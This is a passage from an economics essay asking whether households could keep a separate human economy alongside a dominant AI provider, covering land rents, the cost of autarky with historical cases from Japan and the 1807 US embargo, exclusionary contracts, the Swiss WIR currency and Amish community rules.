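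| If labour and capital both double, output | Machines are imperfect substitutes | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | Wages may rise or fall | Wages fall |
| doubles | Wages rise | Wages may rise or fall |
| more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

A shortage of land puts the valley in the top row. If Tabarrok is right about imperfect substitution, wages there may fall but don't have to.

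Trammell thinks that this shortage has little effect today, because payments for natural resources make up a relatively small share of output. If land's power in the valley's formula were 0.05 instead of 0.2, with labour's raised to 0.95, productivity would have to rise by only 12 per cent to offset a tenfold increase in labour. The small share is a good reason not to expect land to pull wages down soon, but it is a weaker guide to an economy with a hundred times as much labour, which Trammell's approximation does not cover. The Cobb-Douglas function also keeps land's share constant. If producers cannot easily manage with less land, its share grows as it becomes scarcer, and wages fall faster than in the table.

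In the middle row, where machines are perfect substitutes for workers, introducing robots is like increasing the population, and the effect on wages depends on what a robot costs to build. Wages fall if robots are cheap, but they rise if each robot takes a lot of capital, because most of the new wealth then goes into equipment that makes people more productive.

Wages can also fall without any shortage of land if capital moves to places where nobody works. Suppose a worker's output is proportional to the square root of her equipment. With 100 units she makes 200 a year and receives half, and the last unit adds 1 to her output. If an automated plant offers a return of 2 on every unit of capital, owners move equipment there until the last unit left with the worker also adds 2. She then has 25 units and makes 100, so her pay falls from 100 to 50. This can happen even when machines are imperfect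 substitutes for workers and doubling all inputs doubles output, so the "wages rise" in the middle row holds only if all capital is alike. In a discussion with Barnett under the post, Trammell took no position on how likely his conditions were, but said that this movement of capital might make him the more pessimistic of the two.

A parallel human economy can protect itself better from a loss of tools than from a shortage of land. Its members could keep their tools and, if their workshops were good enough, make more, but they could not make more land. By keeping their tools, they would give up the higher return from the automated plant, but they could go on producing as before.

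### Who gets outbid for food and power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a shortage could affect people who have to buy what they need. AI systems might outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Food and heating could become unaffordable even while the economy produced more every year and entertainment was almost free. Suppliers might also stop making goods for people whose spending had become a small part of the total. In the valley, the factory that makes tractor parts might switch to data-centre parts because they would earn more from the same floor space.

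Kulveit and colleagues present this as an extreme case and do not estimate its probability. In their milder case, people keep or even increase their wealth but lose influence over what the economy produces. The extreme case requires AI users to want the same resources as people, which may not be true at first. Data centres need large amounts of silicon, for example, which households hardly buy. As AI spread, it would need more of the sites and electricity that people also want. The human population could shrink without anyone starving, since many couples might decide they couldn't afford enough space to raise children.

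Rents can also rise when AI uses no land. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) studies an economy with one automated good, one good in fixed supply and a third good used to measure prices. It finds that automation raises the rent of the fixed good if and only if it reduces real spending on the automated one. Suppose each household spends 60 of its 100 on automated goods, leaving 40 for land and other things, and the price of automated goods then halves. If households buy 50% more automated goods, each spends 45 on them and has 55 left, so they bid up the price of land. If they buy three times as many, each spends 90 and has only 10 left for land and other things.

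In the first case, goods become cheaper for households but homes become more expensive, and landowners receive part of the benefit of automation. Leaving the provider would not protect a household from higher home prices, because it would still have to outbid neighbours who had saved money by staying.

Electricity can be less of a constraint than land. A new data centre raises the valley's electricity price if the power station or the line into the valley is already at its limit. If the utility can add capacity at the same cost as before, the price comes back down once it has built enough. But if the valley depends on one river and has no room for another dam, the high price can last. The price during a construction delay is therefore poor evidence of what a household would pay for decades. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* makes the same point about compute, arguing that a fixed quantity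 earns a lasting rent only if demand keeps exceeding what it can process.

### What tenants and owners can keep

A household in the valley makes 20 a year on its plot and needs 10 to live. It pays 4 in rent, which leaves 16. AI users then bid the rent up to 25, about the level in the table when total labour is ten times what it was. A tenant can't stay on the plot, because the rent is more than everything the household produces.

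The tenant could rent less land. With a tenth of the plot, the household would make 12.6, pay 2.5 in rent and keep 10.1, just enough to live on. If AI labour kept growing until total labour was a hundred times what it had been, the household could keep at most 6.4, whatever size plot it rented.

A household that owns its plot still makes 20 and pays no rent, so its fallback income has not changed. Leaving has become more expensive, however, because the household gives up the 25 it could get by leasing the land, and so loses 5 a year. If its members could also earn a wage of 10 elsewhere, the loss is 15. The owner can still leave by accepting this loss, but a tenant who cannot afford any plot has no choice, because whoever owns the land decides who may farm it.

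If the government taxes half the rental value of all land, the owner must pay 12.5 whether or not anyone rents the plot. That leaves 7.5, too little to live on, although the household produces as much as before. Leasing out the land would bring in 12.5 after tax, and a wage of 10 elsewhere would raise the household's income to 22.5. The tax therefore pushes the owner back into the wider economy, even if the government did not intend this. Other governments have deliberately designed land laws and taxes to force people into work.

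The household could bear a tax of at most 40 per cent at a rent of 25, but at a rent of 159, a tax of just over 6 per cent would leave it with less than 10.

### Reserving land and sharing its rent

Economists often favour taxes on land because a tax does not reduce the supply of land. AI would also raise land values without any effort by the owners, so a government could tax the gain to compensate people who live on wages. A landowner who wants to leave the AI provider's market needs some protection from that tax.

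The government could share the revenue equally. With a thousand plots and a thousand households, each household would get 12.5. The owner of an average plot would pay 12.5, get it back and keep the full 20. A tenant with a tenth of a plot would have 22.6, more than the 16 that tenants had before AGI. Owners of larger plots would pay more than they received. The scheme works only while the government is willing to keep paying. If the payments stopped but the tax remained, the owner would be back at 7.5. The payment per household would also shrink if the population grew faster than rents.

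Another remedy is to reserve some land for people and forbid its owners to sell or lease it to AI users. Without the ban, many owners would probably sell. An AI user who earned more from a plot could outbid any human buyer, and people may be less patient than AI systems when offered a large sum. The ban would preserve the household's 20 a year but prevent it from gaining the 15 available from leasing the plot and working elsewhere. The household would also find it harder to borrow against the land, and the wider economy would lose whatever AI could have produced on it.

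A ban on sales would not give tenants land, so the government would have to assign them plots and decide what to do when their children needed their own. It would also have to change how it taxed reserved land. If it assessed a plot at the old farming rent of 4, a 50% tax would take 2 and leave the owner 18. If it kept assessing the plot at 25, she could not live on what remained after tax, and the law would forbid her to lease the plot to the people bidding for it.

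Energy needs a different rule, because people use it up. The government could give each household a permanent right to a certain amount of electricity a year, or pay it an income that rose with energy prices. A fixed payment would buy half as much electricity if the price doubled. A right to electricity would protect the household better, provided someone maintained the power station and the line. But electricity reserved for households would be unavailable to other users, including the farms and factories that supplied those households.

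People could also own shares in land and energy companies. Trammell expects most people's income after full automation to come from investments or redistribution. He adds that governments might redistribute more than they do now, because heavy taxes can discourage productive people from working but would not discourage robots. For a tenant, a share in land would be more useful than a fixed sum of money. A share that paid the rent of one average plot would bring in 4 before AGI and 25 afterwards, so the household could afford its plot at either price and keep the 20 it produced. But the household would have to get the share before land became expensive, or receive it from someone who already owned one.

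## How much a smaller, separate economy would lose

A household that owns its plot may still make less than 20 a year after it leaves the market. Before, it made 20 using a tractor, diesel and veterinary drugs from factories that sold to millions of people. A valley of a thousand households would buy too little to keep such factories busy. Restrepo's proof assumes constant returns to scale, which excludes this problem.

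### What a small market can support

Adam Smith gave the classic explanation in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), in the chapter *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*. A nailer could make 1,000 nails a day, or 300,000 in a working year. Nobody in the remote Highlands of Scotland could live by making nails, because he could not have sold even 1,000 a year there. The nearest smith had to make them along with everything else of iron. In Smith's lectures, quoted in the notes to Econlib's online edition, a smith unused to making nails struggles to make 300 or 400 poor ones a day, while a boy who does nothing else easily makes 2,000 good ones.

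The valley's thousand households, perhaps 3,000 people, could keep a doctor, a pharmacist and several carpenters busy. A region of a few million could also support a large hospital, a cement works and a foundry. Medicines usually need a market closer to the size of a country, because much of the cost of making them is the same however little the factory produces. Suppose one person in two hundred needs insulin, and the plant, its staff and its safety tests cost $3 million a year regardless of output.

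| Population | People who need insulin | Fixed cost per patient each year |
|---|---|---|
| Valley, 3,000 | 15 | $200,000 |
| Region, 3 million | 15,000 | $200 |
| Country, 60 million | 300,000 | $10 |

People in the valley could try a cruder method, such as extracting insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle, as the first manufacturers did. They would still need chemists to purify and test it, and only fifteen patients would share the cost.

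Machine tools, such as the lathes that cut parts for other machines, pose a milder version of the same problem. The valley may need a new lathe only once in ten years, so a lathe maker there would have too few customers, as the nailer did. But a good lathe lasts for decades, and the households could buy spares before they left, whereas insulin spoils. Computer chips are harder still, because a modern chip plant costs billions of dollars and depends on equipment and materials from several countries. Even a large country would struggle to make advanced chips alone. A parallel human economy would probably have to import chips, salvage old ones or use machines that don't need them.

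Cheap transport can join distant places into one large market. Smith calculated that six or eight men with a ship could carry as much between London and Edinburgh's port as fifty wagons with a hundred men and four hundred horses. A thousand valleys with cheap transport between them could therefore support industries that none could support alone. But they might depend on the dominant provider to carry their goods. Smith noted that countries downstream on a river can always obstruct the trade of those upstream. A provider that ran the ports and lorries could similarly obstruct trade between the valleys.

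### A formula for the cost of autarky

Economists can estimate the cost of giving up all outside trade without knowing the details of every industry. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, show that many widely used models of trade give the same answer once two numbers are known:

loss of real income = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

Here λ is the share of a community's spending that goes to its own goods. The trade elasticity, ε, measures how strongly people turn away from imports when trading becomes more expensive. If ε is 5, a 1 per cent rise in the cost of importing goods cuts spending on them by about 5 per cent relative to spending on home goods. A high value means people can easily replace what they import.

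The formula is easiest to derive in the simplest of these models, where each place makes its own kind of good and people buy some of every kind. Let *p* be the price of the valley's own goods and *P* the average price of everything its households buy. The cheaper outside goods are, the lower *P* is compared with *p*, and the less the households spend on their own goods:

λ = (*P* ÷ *p*)^ε

The households earn their income by selling their own goods, so their real income is *p* ÷ *P*, which equals 1 ÷ λ^(1/ε). Without trade they buy only their own goods, so *P* equals *p* and real income is 1. If λ is 0.2 and ε is 5, real income with trade is 1.38, and losing trade reduces it by 27.5 per cent.

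| Share of spending on own goods (λ) | Loss if ε = 10 | Loss if ε = 5 | Loss if ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 12.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.2 | 14.9% | 27.5% | 55.3% |
| 0.05 | 25.9% | 45.1% | 77.6% |

Using elasticities between 5 and 10, Arkolakis and colleagues calculate a loss of only 0.7 to 1.4 per cent for the United States in 2000, when imports took 7 per cent of spending. The valley would be near the bottom of the table, because it buys nearly everything from one provider.

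The formula can badly understate the loss of essential inputs because it uses one average elasticity for everything people buy, although some imports are far harder to replace than others. Suppose the valley makes nine-tenths of what it uses and buys only medicines, fuel and spare parts from outside. At an elasticity of 5, the formula gives a loss of 2.1 per cent if that trade stopped, but the actual loss could be much larger because households can't easily replace goods such as antibiotics.

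Arkolakis and colleagues acknowledge that the simple formula fails when an economy has several sectors, and they derive more general versions. If households spend a fixed share of their income on each sector, each sector can have its own λ and ε. Suppose the valley spends a tenth of its income on these essentials, makes 1 per cent of them itself and has an elasticity of 1 for them. Autarky would then reduce its real income to 0.01^0.1, or 0.63, of its previous level. This is a loss of 37 per cent, although the valley's imports before autarky are almost exactly the same as in the earlier example.

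Spending is also a poor guide to what an input is worth. A fuel pump may cost a farmer 2% of her yearly income, but without one she may lose the harvest. The simplest model assumes that the valley can make more of its own goods at the same cost per unit. That assumption leaves out the nailer's problem, so the formula is more reliable for a large country than for a thousand households.

### Japan before and after 1859

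Few countries have come close to autarky, and Japan is the best-documented case. From 1639 its rulers forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and let only Dutch and Chinese merchants trade, under tight limits. The Dutch could send one ship a year, to a tiny island in Nagasaki harbour. By the mid-1840s exports came to 1.2 cents a person. Western powers forced Japan to open its ports in July 1859 and accept very low tariffs. By the early 1870s imports per person had grown about a hundredfold.

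Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, used Japan's opening to foreign trade as a natural experiment. They asked how much richer Japan would have had to be in 1851–53 to afford what it could have consumed with free trade. They took the goods Japan traded in 1868–75, reduced the quantities to account for economic growth, and valued them at 1851–53 prices. For example, if a village trades away grain worth 10 at home for a coat that would have cost 15 to make there, it gains at most 5. It may gain less, because the extra grain may have cost more per sack to grow than before.

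By this method, trade would have raised Japan's real income by at most 8 or 9 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the measured gain came from woollen cloth and muskets. Japan had no sheep, and its weapons had barely improved in two hundred years. Bernhofen and Brown had to infer what these goods were worth under autarky from the high prices of the few that the Dutch and Chinese brought in. The result therefore depends heavily on a rough estimate, but it fits the point about essential inputs, since most of the measured gain came from a few goods that Japan could not make well or at all.

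Bernhofen and Brown deliberately exclude foreign technology from their estimate. Japan imported almost no modern machinery during its first fifteen years of open trade, so the estimate for that period measures only the gain from exchanging goods. J. Richard Huber had earlier estimated the benefit at up to 65 per cent, but his estimate covered years when new technology was arriving and relied on urban workers' wages. Bernhofen and Brown reject it as a measure of the gains from exchange, though they think the long-run effects of trade on growth are probably much larger than their own figure.

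### The American embargo of 1807–09

In December 1807, after the British and French navies had repeatedly seized American ships, Congress chose to close off the United States by banning American ships from sailing to foreign ports. The ban lasted until March 1809. The prices of the main American exports fell by about 27 per cent at home, while imported goods became about a third more expensive.

*The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin 2005) estimated the embargo's cost from these prices. In 1807 Americans had bought $85 million of foreign goods for their own use and earned $91 million from exports and shipping. At the embargo's prices, the same imports would have cost about $113 million and the same exports and shipping would have earned about $66 million, a gap of $47 million. Subtracting tariff revenue, foreign transfers and what Americans saved by making or buying other goods left a loss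 of $33 million, or about 4.9 per cent of national income (range 4.2 to 5.5 per cent). The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions, and Irwin's 2001 draft had put the loss at about 8 per cent.

Esposito (2020), in *Estimating the welfare costs of autarky*, applied the formula of Arkolakis and colleagues to the same episode. The share of spending on American goods rose from 83 to 91 per cent. Price data from 1792 to 1807 implied a trade elasticity of about 2.6, lower than the 5 to 10 that Arkolakis and colleagues used for the United States in 2000. The estimated welfare loss was 3.6 per cent, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 8.1. Because some trade had continued, Esposito's figures imply a larger loss, about 7 per cent, under complete autarky.

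When the average loss is 5 per cent, some people can lose much more than others. New England's merchants lived by shipping, and the region's members of the House of Representatives first supported the embargo by 19 votes to 15, then opposed it by 28 to 1. In the valley, the fifteen people who needed insulin could lose far more than the merchants did, even if the average household lost little.

### Why withdrawal from an AI economy could cost more

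Leaving a dominant provider could mean losing more than 5 or 10 per cent. Japan had about 30 million people, and both Japan and the United States grew their own food and had craftsmen in most trades. Nearly half of American imports were goods such as sugar, coffee, tea and wine, which people missed but did not need to keep their farms running. If the valley's clinics, tractors and accounts all ran on the provider's systems, leaving would disrupt its households' work as well as limit what they could buy.

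The productivity gap would also be larger. British manufacturers cut the real price of cotton cloth by about three-quarters between the 1780s and 1840. That was enough to move up to a fifth of Japan's labour force out of cotton once the country opened to trade. An AI economy might cut the price of almost everything by more than that. Japan was also opening to trade, not withdrawing from it as the valley would, and its people had never organised their work around foreign suppliers. The American case involved withdrawal, but it lasted 14 months, and merchants could wait for it to end.

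The yearly loss would not necessarily grow if the withdrawal lasted longer. Irwin expects that American manufacturers could have replaced far more imports if they had had more time. But the valley would run out of spare parts, and whether its workshops learned to make new ones before then would depend on the valley's size and skills.

### Falling behind without becoming poorer

The size of the loss depends on whether leaving is compared with staying in the provider's market or with life before the provider existed. Suppose a household on its own would have a real income of 20 a year, as its parents did, but the provider's cheap goods would raise that to 2,000. If it left, it would lose 99 per cent of its real income but be no poorer than its parents were. Leaving could therefore preserve earlier living standards even if hardly anybody would choose to do it.

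Japan shows that relative decline can also matter to people who are content with what they have. Before 1853, its output per person was probably still growing by a few tenths of a per cent a year, but Western industry and weaponry were advancing much faster. When an American naval squadron arrived in Tokyo's harbour that year, Japan was too weak to refuse a treaty. Some Japanese leaders still tried to restrict trade, but Western ships shelled Shimonoseki in 1864, and the attempts ended within two years. Japan had maintained its autarky for two centuries at a modest economic cost, but it fell too far behind to keep that choice. If a parallel human economy had a hostile neighbour and fell behind in defence, its cost barrier could become a control barrier, because the neighbour could force it to trade.

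A separate community could keep its old standard of medical care for a time while outsiders began to cure diseases that its doctors could not. Its members would be worse off than outsiders but no worse off than before, although someone with a cancer that only outsiders could cure would probably want to leave. Care could eventually get worse even by the community's own past standard, because bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics and a clinic that keeps using the same drugs will gradually cure fewer patients.

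The gap matters for imports if the valley sells goods that AI can also make. Suppose a year's insulin costs as much as ten loads of timber. If AI halves the price of insulin but cuts the price of timber by 90%, the valley needs fifty loads to buy the same insulin. If the price of timber holds steady instead, it needs only five. A poor community can therefore benefit from its neighbours' progress as long as they still want something it makes. Japan benefited because foreigners wanted its silk and tea. Bernhofen and Brown cite an estimate that a given quantity of Japanese exports bought about 2.8 times as many imports within six years after Japan opened to trade.

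### Leaving before the workshops close

People lose less by leaving while human firms, tools and suppliers are still operating. If a valley has a working dispensary, forge and mill, its residents can switch them to serving one another within weeks. If these closed ten years ago, the residents must find premises, train people and persuade suppliers to return, and those suppliers may have closed too. The mill may need a part from the forge, which needs steel from a foundry that has no other customers.

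The two historical cases suggest how long such changes take. Philadelphia's manufacturers made more carpets, glass, soap and cloth during the embargo, but an index of American industry shows almost no growth in 1808 among the larger firms that competed with imports. The index leaves out blacksmiths and home weavers, who may have done better. In Japan, new mulberry trees took about three years to feed silkworms, and tea bushes took about four to become fully productive. Silk output more than doubled within ten years. But Japanese farmers already knew how to make silk and tea. Western industrial methods spread much more slowly, partly because craftsmen lacked the skills to use them.

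Neither case measures the cost of rebuilding an industry that has closed. The embargo was too short, and Japan was expanding old trades or learning new ones. Rebuilding a lost industry would probably cost more than expanding an existing one but less than starting a new one, since manuals and some old machines might survive after the experienced workers had gone.

Even a temporary drop in output can make exit impossible. Suppose a household needs 10 units of goods a year to live. Outside the provider's market, it could make only 8 a year for the first four years, while the separate economy rebuilds, and 20 a year after that. It would need savings of at least 8 units to cover the shortfall of 2 a year. A household without savings would have to borrow, and if the provider is the only lender, it can prevent the exit by refusing the loan.

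The valley could reduce this risk by keeping some workshops open before it needs them. Suppose its machine shop loses 100 a year, or 0.1 per household, because the provider's parts are cheaper. If the shop closed, reopening it would cost 2,000 and take three years, and the valley would lose 1,000 of output in each of those years, for a total loss of 5,000. Ignoring interest, a subsidy of 100 a year is worth paying if the chance of having to leave in any given year is above 2 per cent. The subsidy is useful only if the shop can still get steel and cutting tools, so a region that also kept a foundry and a toolmaker would be much better prepared than a valley that kept one shop.

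## Whether members would keep trading with one another

Even with enough land and people, the valley's economy would last only if its households kept buying from one another even though they could still buy from the dominant provider. They might need a rule against outside trade, or each household might find local trade the better deal without one. If households follow their own interest, whether each one stays depends on how many others it expects to stay.

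Suppose each household makes 20 a year when all thousand belong to the parallel human economy. When some leave, the rest have fewer customers and fewer trades to buy from, so each makes proportionally less:

value of staying = 20 × share of households that stay

A household that goes back to the provider gets 15.

| Households that stay | Value of staying | Value of going back |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 15 |
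| 800 | 16 | 15 |
| 750 | 15 | 15 |
| 700 | 14 | 15 |
| 100 | 2 | 15 |

Staying pays only if more than 75 per cent of the households stay. If everyone expects that, they need no rule to keep them from leaving, because a household that left would lose up to 5 a year. But a rumour that 300 households were about to leave would make leaving sensible for the other 700, and they would all end up with 15 instead of 20. Some households would probably stay, even at 10, out of loyalty or dislike of the provider. They would slow the collapse, but would be certain to stop it only if they made up more than 75 per cent of the households.

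### A good offer that lasts one year

The provider could also draw households away without waiting for a rumour, by offering every household terms worth 21 for one year. Staying in the valley's economy is never worth more than 20, so each household does better by accepting, whatever the others do. A household might plan to come back the year after, but if they all make that plan, the workshops lose their customers at once. When the year is over, the provider can cut its terms to 5. A household that went back alone would find almost nobody to trade with, and more than 250 would have to go back together for any of them to do better than 5.

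The offer would cost the provider 6,000 more than its usual terms if all thousand households took it. It could instead make the offer to only 251 of them, at an extra cost of about 1,500. Staying would then be worth slightly less than 15 to the other 749, who would leave for the usual terms. The extra cost would be only about 630 if the provider approached households one at a time and offered each slightly more than staying was worth at that point. Cutting the terms from 15 to 5 afterwards could bring the provider 10,000 a year.

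### Contracts that shut out a rival

Economists have studied the same weakness in contracts where customers promise not to buy from a seller's rivals. Aaron Director and Edward Levi argued in 1956 that a monopolist could not profit from such contracts. A customer who signs gives up the lower prices a rival would bring, and this loss is larger than the monopolist's gain because a high price also prevents some purchases that would have benefited both sides. The monopolist therefore could not afford to pay customers enough to sign.

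Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) found in *Naked Exclusion* that this argument can fail when a rival needs a minimum number of customers. Suppose there are 100 customers and a rival needs 15 of them to produce at a reasonable cost. Once 86 have signed a promise not to buy from the rival, it stays away. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, since the rival won't come anyway. The monopolist may therefore pay almost nothing for the signatures. For the valley, the rival is the households' own economy, and the promise would be not to buy from neighbours.

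The monopolist can also ask customers one at a time, in public. In an example from Rasmusen and colleagues, it needs 90 signatures out of 100, earns 10 from each customer if it keeps the rival out, and costs each customer 14 by doing so. Paying 90 customers 14 each would take 1,260, more than the 1,000 it stands to earn. But once it has paid 70 of them, it can't recover that money, and 20 more signatures would cost 280 and secure 300 from the remaining 30 customers. The next ten customers can see that the monopolist will pay the last twenty if it must, so refusing would change nothing, and they sign for free. The same reasoning then works backwards to the first 70, who can see that the monopolist will succeed without them, so nobody gets paid.

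This result doesn't hold for every set of numbers. The early customers can safely refuse if customers lose much more than the monopolist gains, or if the monopolist needs too many signatures. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston later corrected parts of the analysis and worked out what a seller can achieve by offering some buyers more than others. In *Naked Exclusion: Reply*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) welcomed the correction and stressed that such contracts are profitable only under limited conditions, including that firms need a minimum scale. The valley's economy meets the scale condition, since it would lose a great deal by being small.

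A provider may be able to keep its buyers without a contract, by charging them different prices. Karlinger and Motta's *Exclusionary Pricing When Scale Matters* studies an established firm and a lower-cost newcomer selling a product that is worthless unless enough people use it. Suppose two equally large buyers would each pay up to 100, the established firm's cost is 60 per buyer, and the newcomer needs both buyers. The established firm can charge one buyer 20 and the other 100, and still cover its costs. The second buyer pays 100 because the newcomer's product is useless to a single customer. To be sure of preventing this, the newcomer would have to charge each buyer no more than 20, so a newcomer with a cost of 50 per buyer can fail even though it is more efficient. If the established firm had to charge both buyers the same price, any newcomer with a cost below 60 could win them, provided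 each buyer expected the other to switch.

The valley is in a weaker position than this newcomer because its economy would usually be less efficient than the provider. But its households know each other, and Rasmusen and colleagues thought exclusion unlikely if customers could communicate easily. A seller therefore has a reason to make sudden offers that expire before customers can talk. In Karlinger and Motta's model, buyers who can switch as a group also avoid outcomes where everyone stays with the established firm only because everyone else does.

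Laboratory experiments suggest that buyers who can talk to one another are better able to stop a seller from shutting out its rival, but less so when the seller can make them different offers. Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion: An Experimental Study of Contracts with Externalities*, had people play a seller and buyers. When the seller had to make everyone the same offer, communication among buyers made exclusion of the rival less likely and the seller's offers more generous. When buyers could communicate, letting the seller make them different offers made exclusion more likely. *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014) found that sellers who approached buyers in sequence shut out the rival significantly more often than those who approached them all at once. Neighbours in a valley may keep promises to one another better than strangers in a laboratory do, but a thousand households would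 have to stick together.

### Deposits, joint bargaining and a way back

The households could each pay a deposit that they would lose if they left. With a deposit of 7, a household that took the offer of 21 would keep only 14, so it would rather stay even if it feared that a quarter of the valley was about to leave. But the provider could offer some households 21 and also refund their deposits. It would have to win over 601 households this way, because the others would lose their deposits if they left for the usual terms, so they would leave only once staying was worth less than 8. This would raise the provider's cost from about 1,500 to about 7,800, still less than the 10,000 it could gain in a year. A deposit of 9, nearly half a year's income, would raise the cost to about 10,500, though approaching households one at a time would again be cheaper. A deposit that large would also trap members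 who had good reasons to leave, such as a sick child or a quarrel with the people running the scheme.

Joint bargaining deals with the problem more directly. If the households answer every offer together, none has to guess what the others will do, and they can compare what they would get over the full ten years by accepting or refusing. They would refuse an offer of 21 for one year followed by nine years at 5, because it totals 66 and staying together for ten years totals 200. They would accept 21 guaranteed for all ten years, which totals 210. The provider would still try to make private offers to the nurses and mechanics, so the households might also insist that any offer to one of them be open to all.

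The third defence is a right to re-form, an agreement that everyone will return on a set date if the provider's terms fall below some level. If the provider believed they would return, it could not cut its terms much below 20 without losing the whole valley at once. Whether it believed this would depend on the condition of the workshops. If reopening them would cost each household the equivalent of 5 a year, the provider could cut its terms to 15 before returning became worthwhile. If the workshops had closed for good, the agreement would be worth very little. Households with new debts or jobs outside may also refuse to come back, so the agreement would need its own penalty for staying away.

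### When money spent outside never comes back

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, give a different reason why people might decline to buy from a more capable AI. In their model, money that a buyer spends outside helps her later only if the seller spends some of it on what she makes. Suppose the valley spends a share *p* of its money on the provider's goods each year, and the provider spends a share *q* of its money on the valley's goods. In the long run the flows in each direction must be equal, which gives

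valley's share of all money = *q* ÷ (*p* + *q*)

Trade is most attractive when the provider spends all its money in the valley, so *q* is 1. If the valley also spends all its money on the provider, it ends up with half the money in the economy. If it buys only from itself, it eventually holds all of it. The provider's goods must therefore be twice as good per dollar to make up for the lost money. If local goods give the valley 10 units of value per dollar and the provider's give 15, buying everything from the provider yields only 7.5 units for each dollar in the economy, compared with 10 from buying locally. If the provider's goods gave 30 units per dollar, buying everything from it would yield 15.

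Cai and colleagues show that two traders will deal with each other in equilibrium only if each at least doubles what it gets per dollar. Not trading is also always an equilibrium, since spending on someone who never buys from you eventually leaves you with nothing. In a case with two humans and two AIs, where the AIs are better suppliers for every buyer, the AIs buy only from each other. A human who bought from them would slowly run out of money, so the humans trade only with each other. Local trade would be in each person's interest even without a rule requiring it.

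This conclusion depends on assumptions that are hard to accept for the valley: the amount of money is fixed, everyone keeps the same spending pattern forever, and a dollar buys the same benefit from a given seller no matter how much one buys or how poor the seller becomes. In an actual market, the valley's prices would fall as its money ran out, and eventually its bread or timber would be cheap enough for the AI economy to buy, which is how comparative advantage normally restores trade. The model also counts only the very long run, but a parent with a sick child would buy the provider's medicine today even if that left the valley with less money in thirty years.

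If households are impatient, a rule is again needed to keep them trading with one another. When one household out of a thousand buys outside, most of the harm falls on neighbours who miss a sale, and the money takes years to drain out of the group. Each household could reasonably ignore its own small part in this.

The model is more useful for studying where money goes next. In one example, a buyer gets a benefit of 9.8 per dollar from one supplier and only 1 from another, yet does very slightly better overall with the second. The first supplier spends 1 per cent of its money on what the buyer makes, while the second spends half. As a result, the buyer ends up with about 27 per cent of all the money by dealing with the second supplier and less than 3 per cent by dealing with the first. The example shows why a community might want a currency that outsiders cannot take away.

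### A Swiss currency for small firms

In 1934, Swiss business people founded the WIR, a currency for trading within a network of firms. It consists of entries in accounts at a cooperative bank. When a carpenter pays a sawmill 1,000 WIR, her balance falls by 1,000 and the sawmill's rises by 1,000, so all balances always add up to zero. Her balance can go below zero, down to a limit, and the bank charges no interest on short overdrafts. The bank counts WIR in Swiss francs but does not exchange them for francs, so a firm that holds WIR has to spend them within the network.

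Stodder (2009), in *Complementary Credit Networks and Macro-Economic Stability*, published the bank's yearly figures, of which four years give the outline:

| Year | Participants | Turnover in millions of WIR |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 814 | 1.1 |
| 1973 | 20,402 | 196.7 |
| 1993 | 76,618 | 2,521 |
| 2003 | 77,668 | 1,650 |

Between 1993 and 2003, turnover fell by about a third although the number of participants hardly changed, so firms were keeping their accounts but using them less. This decline is gentler than the 75 per cent example predicts, probably because Swiss firms can use both currencies. A parallel human economy with partial exit might shrink in the same way, with every household remaining a member but buying a little more from outside each year.

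The WIR network has needed rules to keep its members trading. Stodder and Lietaer (2016), in *The Macro-Stability of Swiss WIR-Bank Credits*, report that registered members, which must be small or medium-sized firms, have to accept at least 30 per cent of the first 2,000 francs of a bill in WIR. Until 1973 members could also sell unwanted WIR for francs at a discount. The bank then banned these sales and began looking for violations. Stodder found some evidence that the ban did harm, since WIR turnover responded more strongly to economic slowdowns before 1973. Some members had defended the discount trade, saying it helped firms through cash shortages.

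A WIR is worth less than a franc because fewer people accept it. Stodder compared 20 used cars advertised for WIR with similar cars in Britain and found the WIR prices 47 per cent higher on average. The sample is small and the comparison crosses a border, so the exact figure is unreliable, but higher prices in WIR are to be expected.

Firms still use WIR because it provides credit that is sometimes hard to get elsewhere. In data from 1948 to 2013, Stodder and Lietaer found that WIR turnover tended to rise when the Swiss economy weakened. Banks lend less to small firms in a recession, and WIR credit partly fills the gap. Larger firms, which can choose how much WIR to accept, then let their small customers pay more of their bills in it. Turnover also tended to be lower when imports made up a larger share of the economy, since foreign suppliers don't normally accept WIR. Cheap goods from a dominant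 provider would resemble those imports, and they would be available in recessions as well as in good years.

The WIR network has never tried to be a separate economy. In 2005 it had 60,703 client firms, about 16 per cent of Swiss firms in the six sectors for which Stodder and Lietaer had figures, and 37 per cent of those in construction. But Stodder calculates that WIR credits in 2003 came to only about one-sixth of one per cent of the ordinary Swiss money supply. Members use francs for most of their business, buy from large companies outside the scheme, and keep their WIR in a licensed Swiss bank that also deals in francs. WIR's record is good evidence that a few simple rules and cheap credit can sustain trade among neighbours for decades, as a supplement to another economy.

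### Church rules among the Amish

The Old Order Amish, a Christian people in the United States and Canada, have kept themselves much more separate. They number roughly 400,000, their population doubles about every twenty years, and about 85 per cent or more of their children join the church as adults. Each local congregation decides which technologies its members may use. Most forbid owning a car or connecting a house to the electric grid, but allow members to hire a driver or run workshop tools on compressed air from a diesel engine. Congregations want families and neighbours to stay dependent on each other, so they judge a machine more by its effect on the community than by how new it is.

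These rules change the numbers in the valley's example. A person without a car does most of her business nearby, so inside trade is worth more to her. Amish children usually finish school at about fourteen, which lowers what they could earn outside. An adult who breaks the promises made at baptism may lose the company of relatives and friends. That threat works like a large deposit that no outsider can refund. Someone who leaves before baptism does not face the same penalty. The strictest groups also seem to keep more of their children than the most permissive ones. Having only eight years of schooling partly makes the decision for a young person, although an admirer would call staying a sign of commitment.

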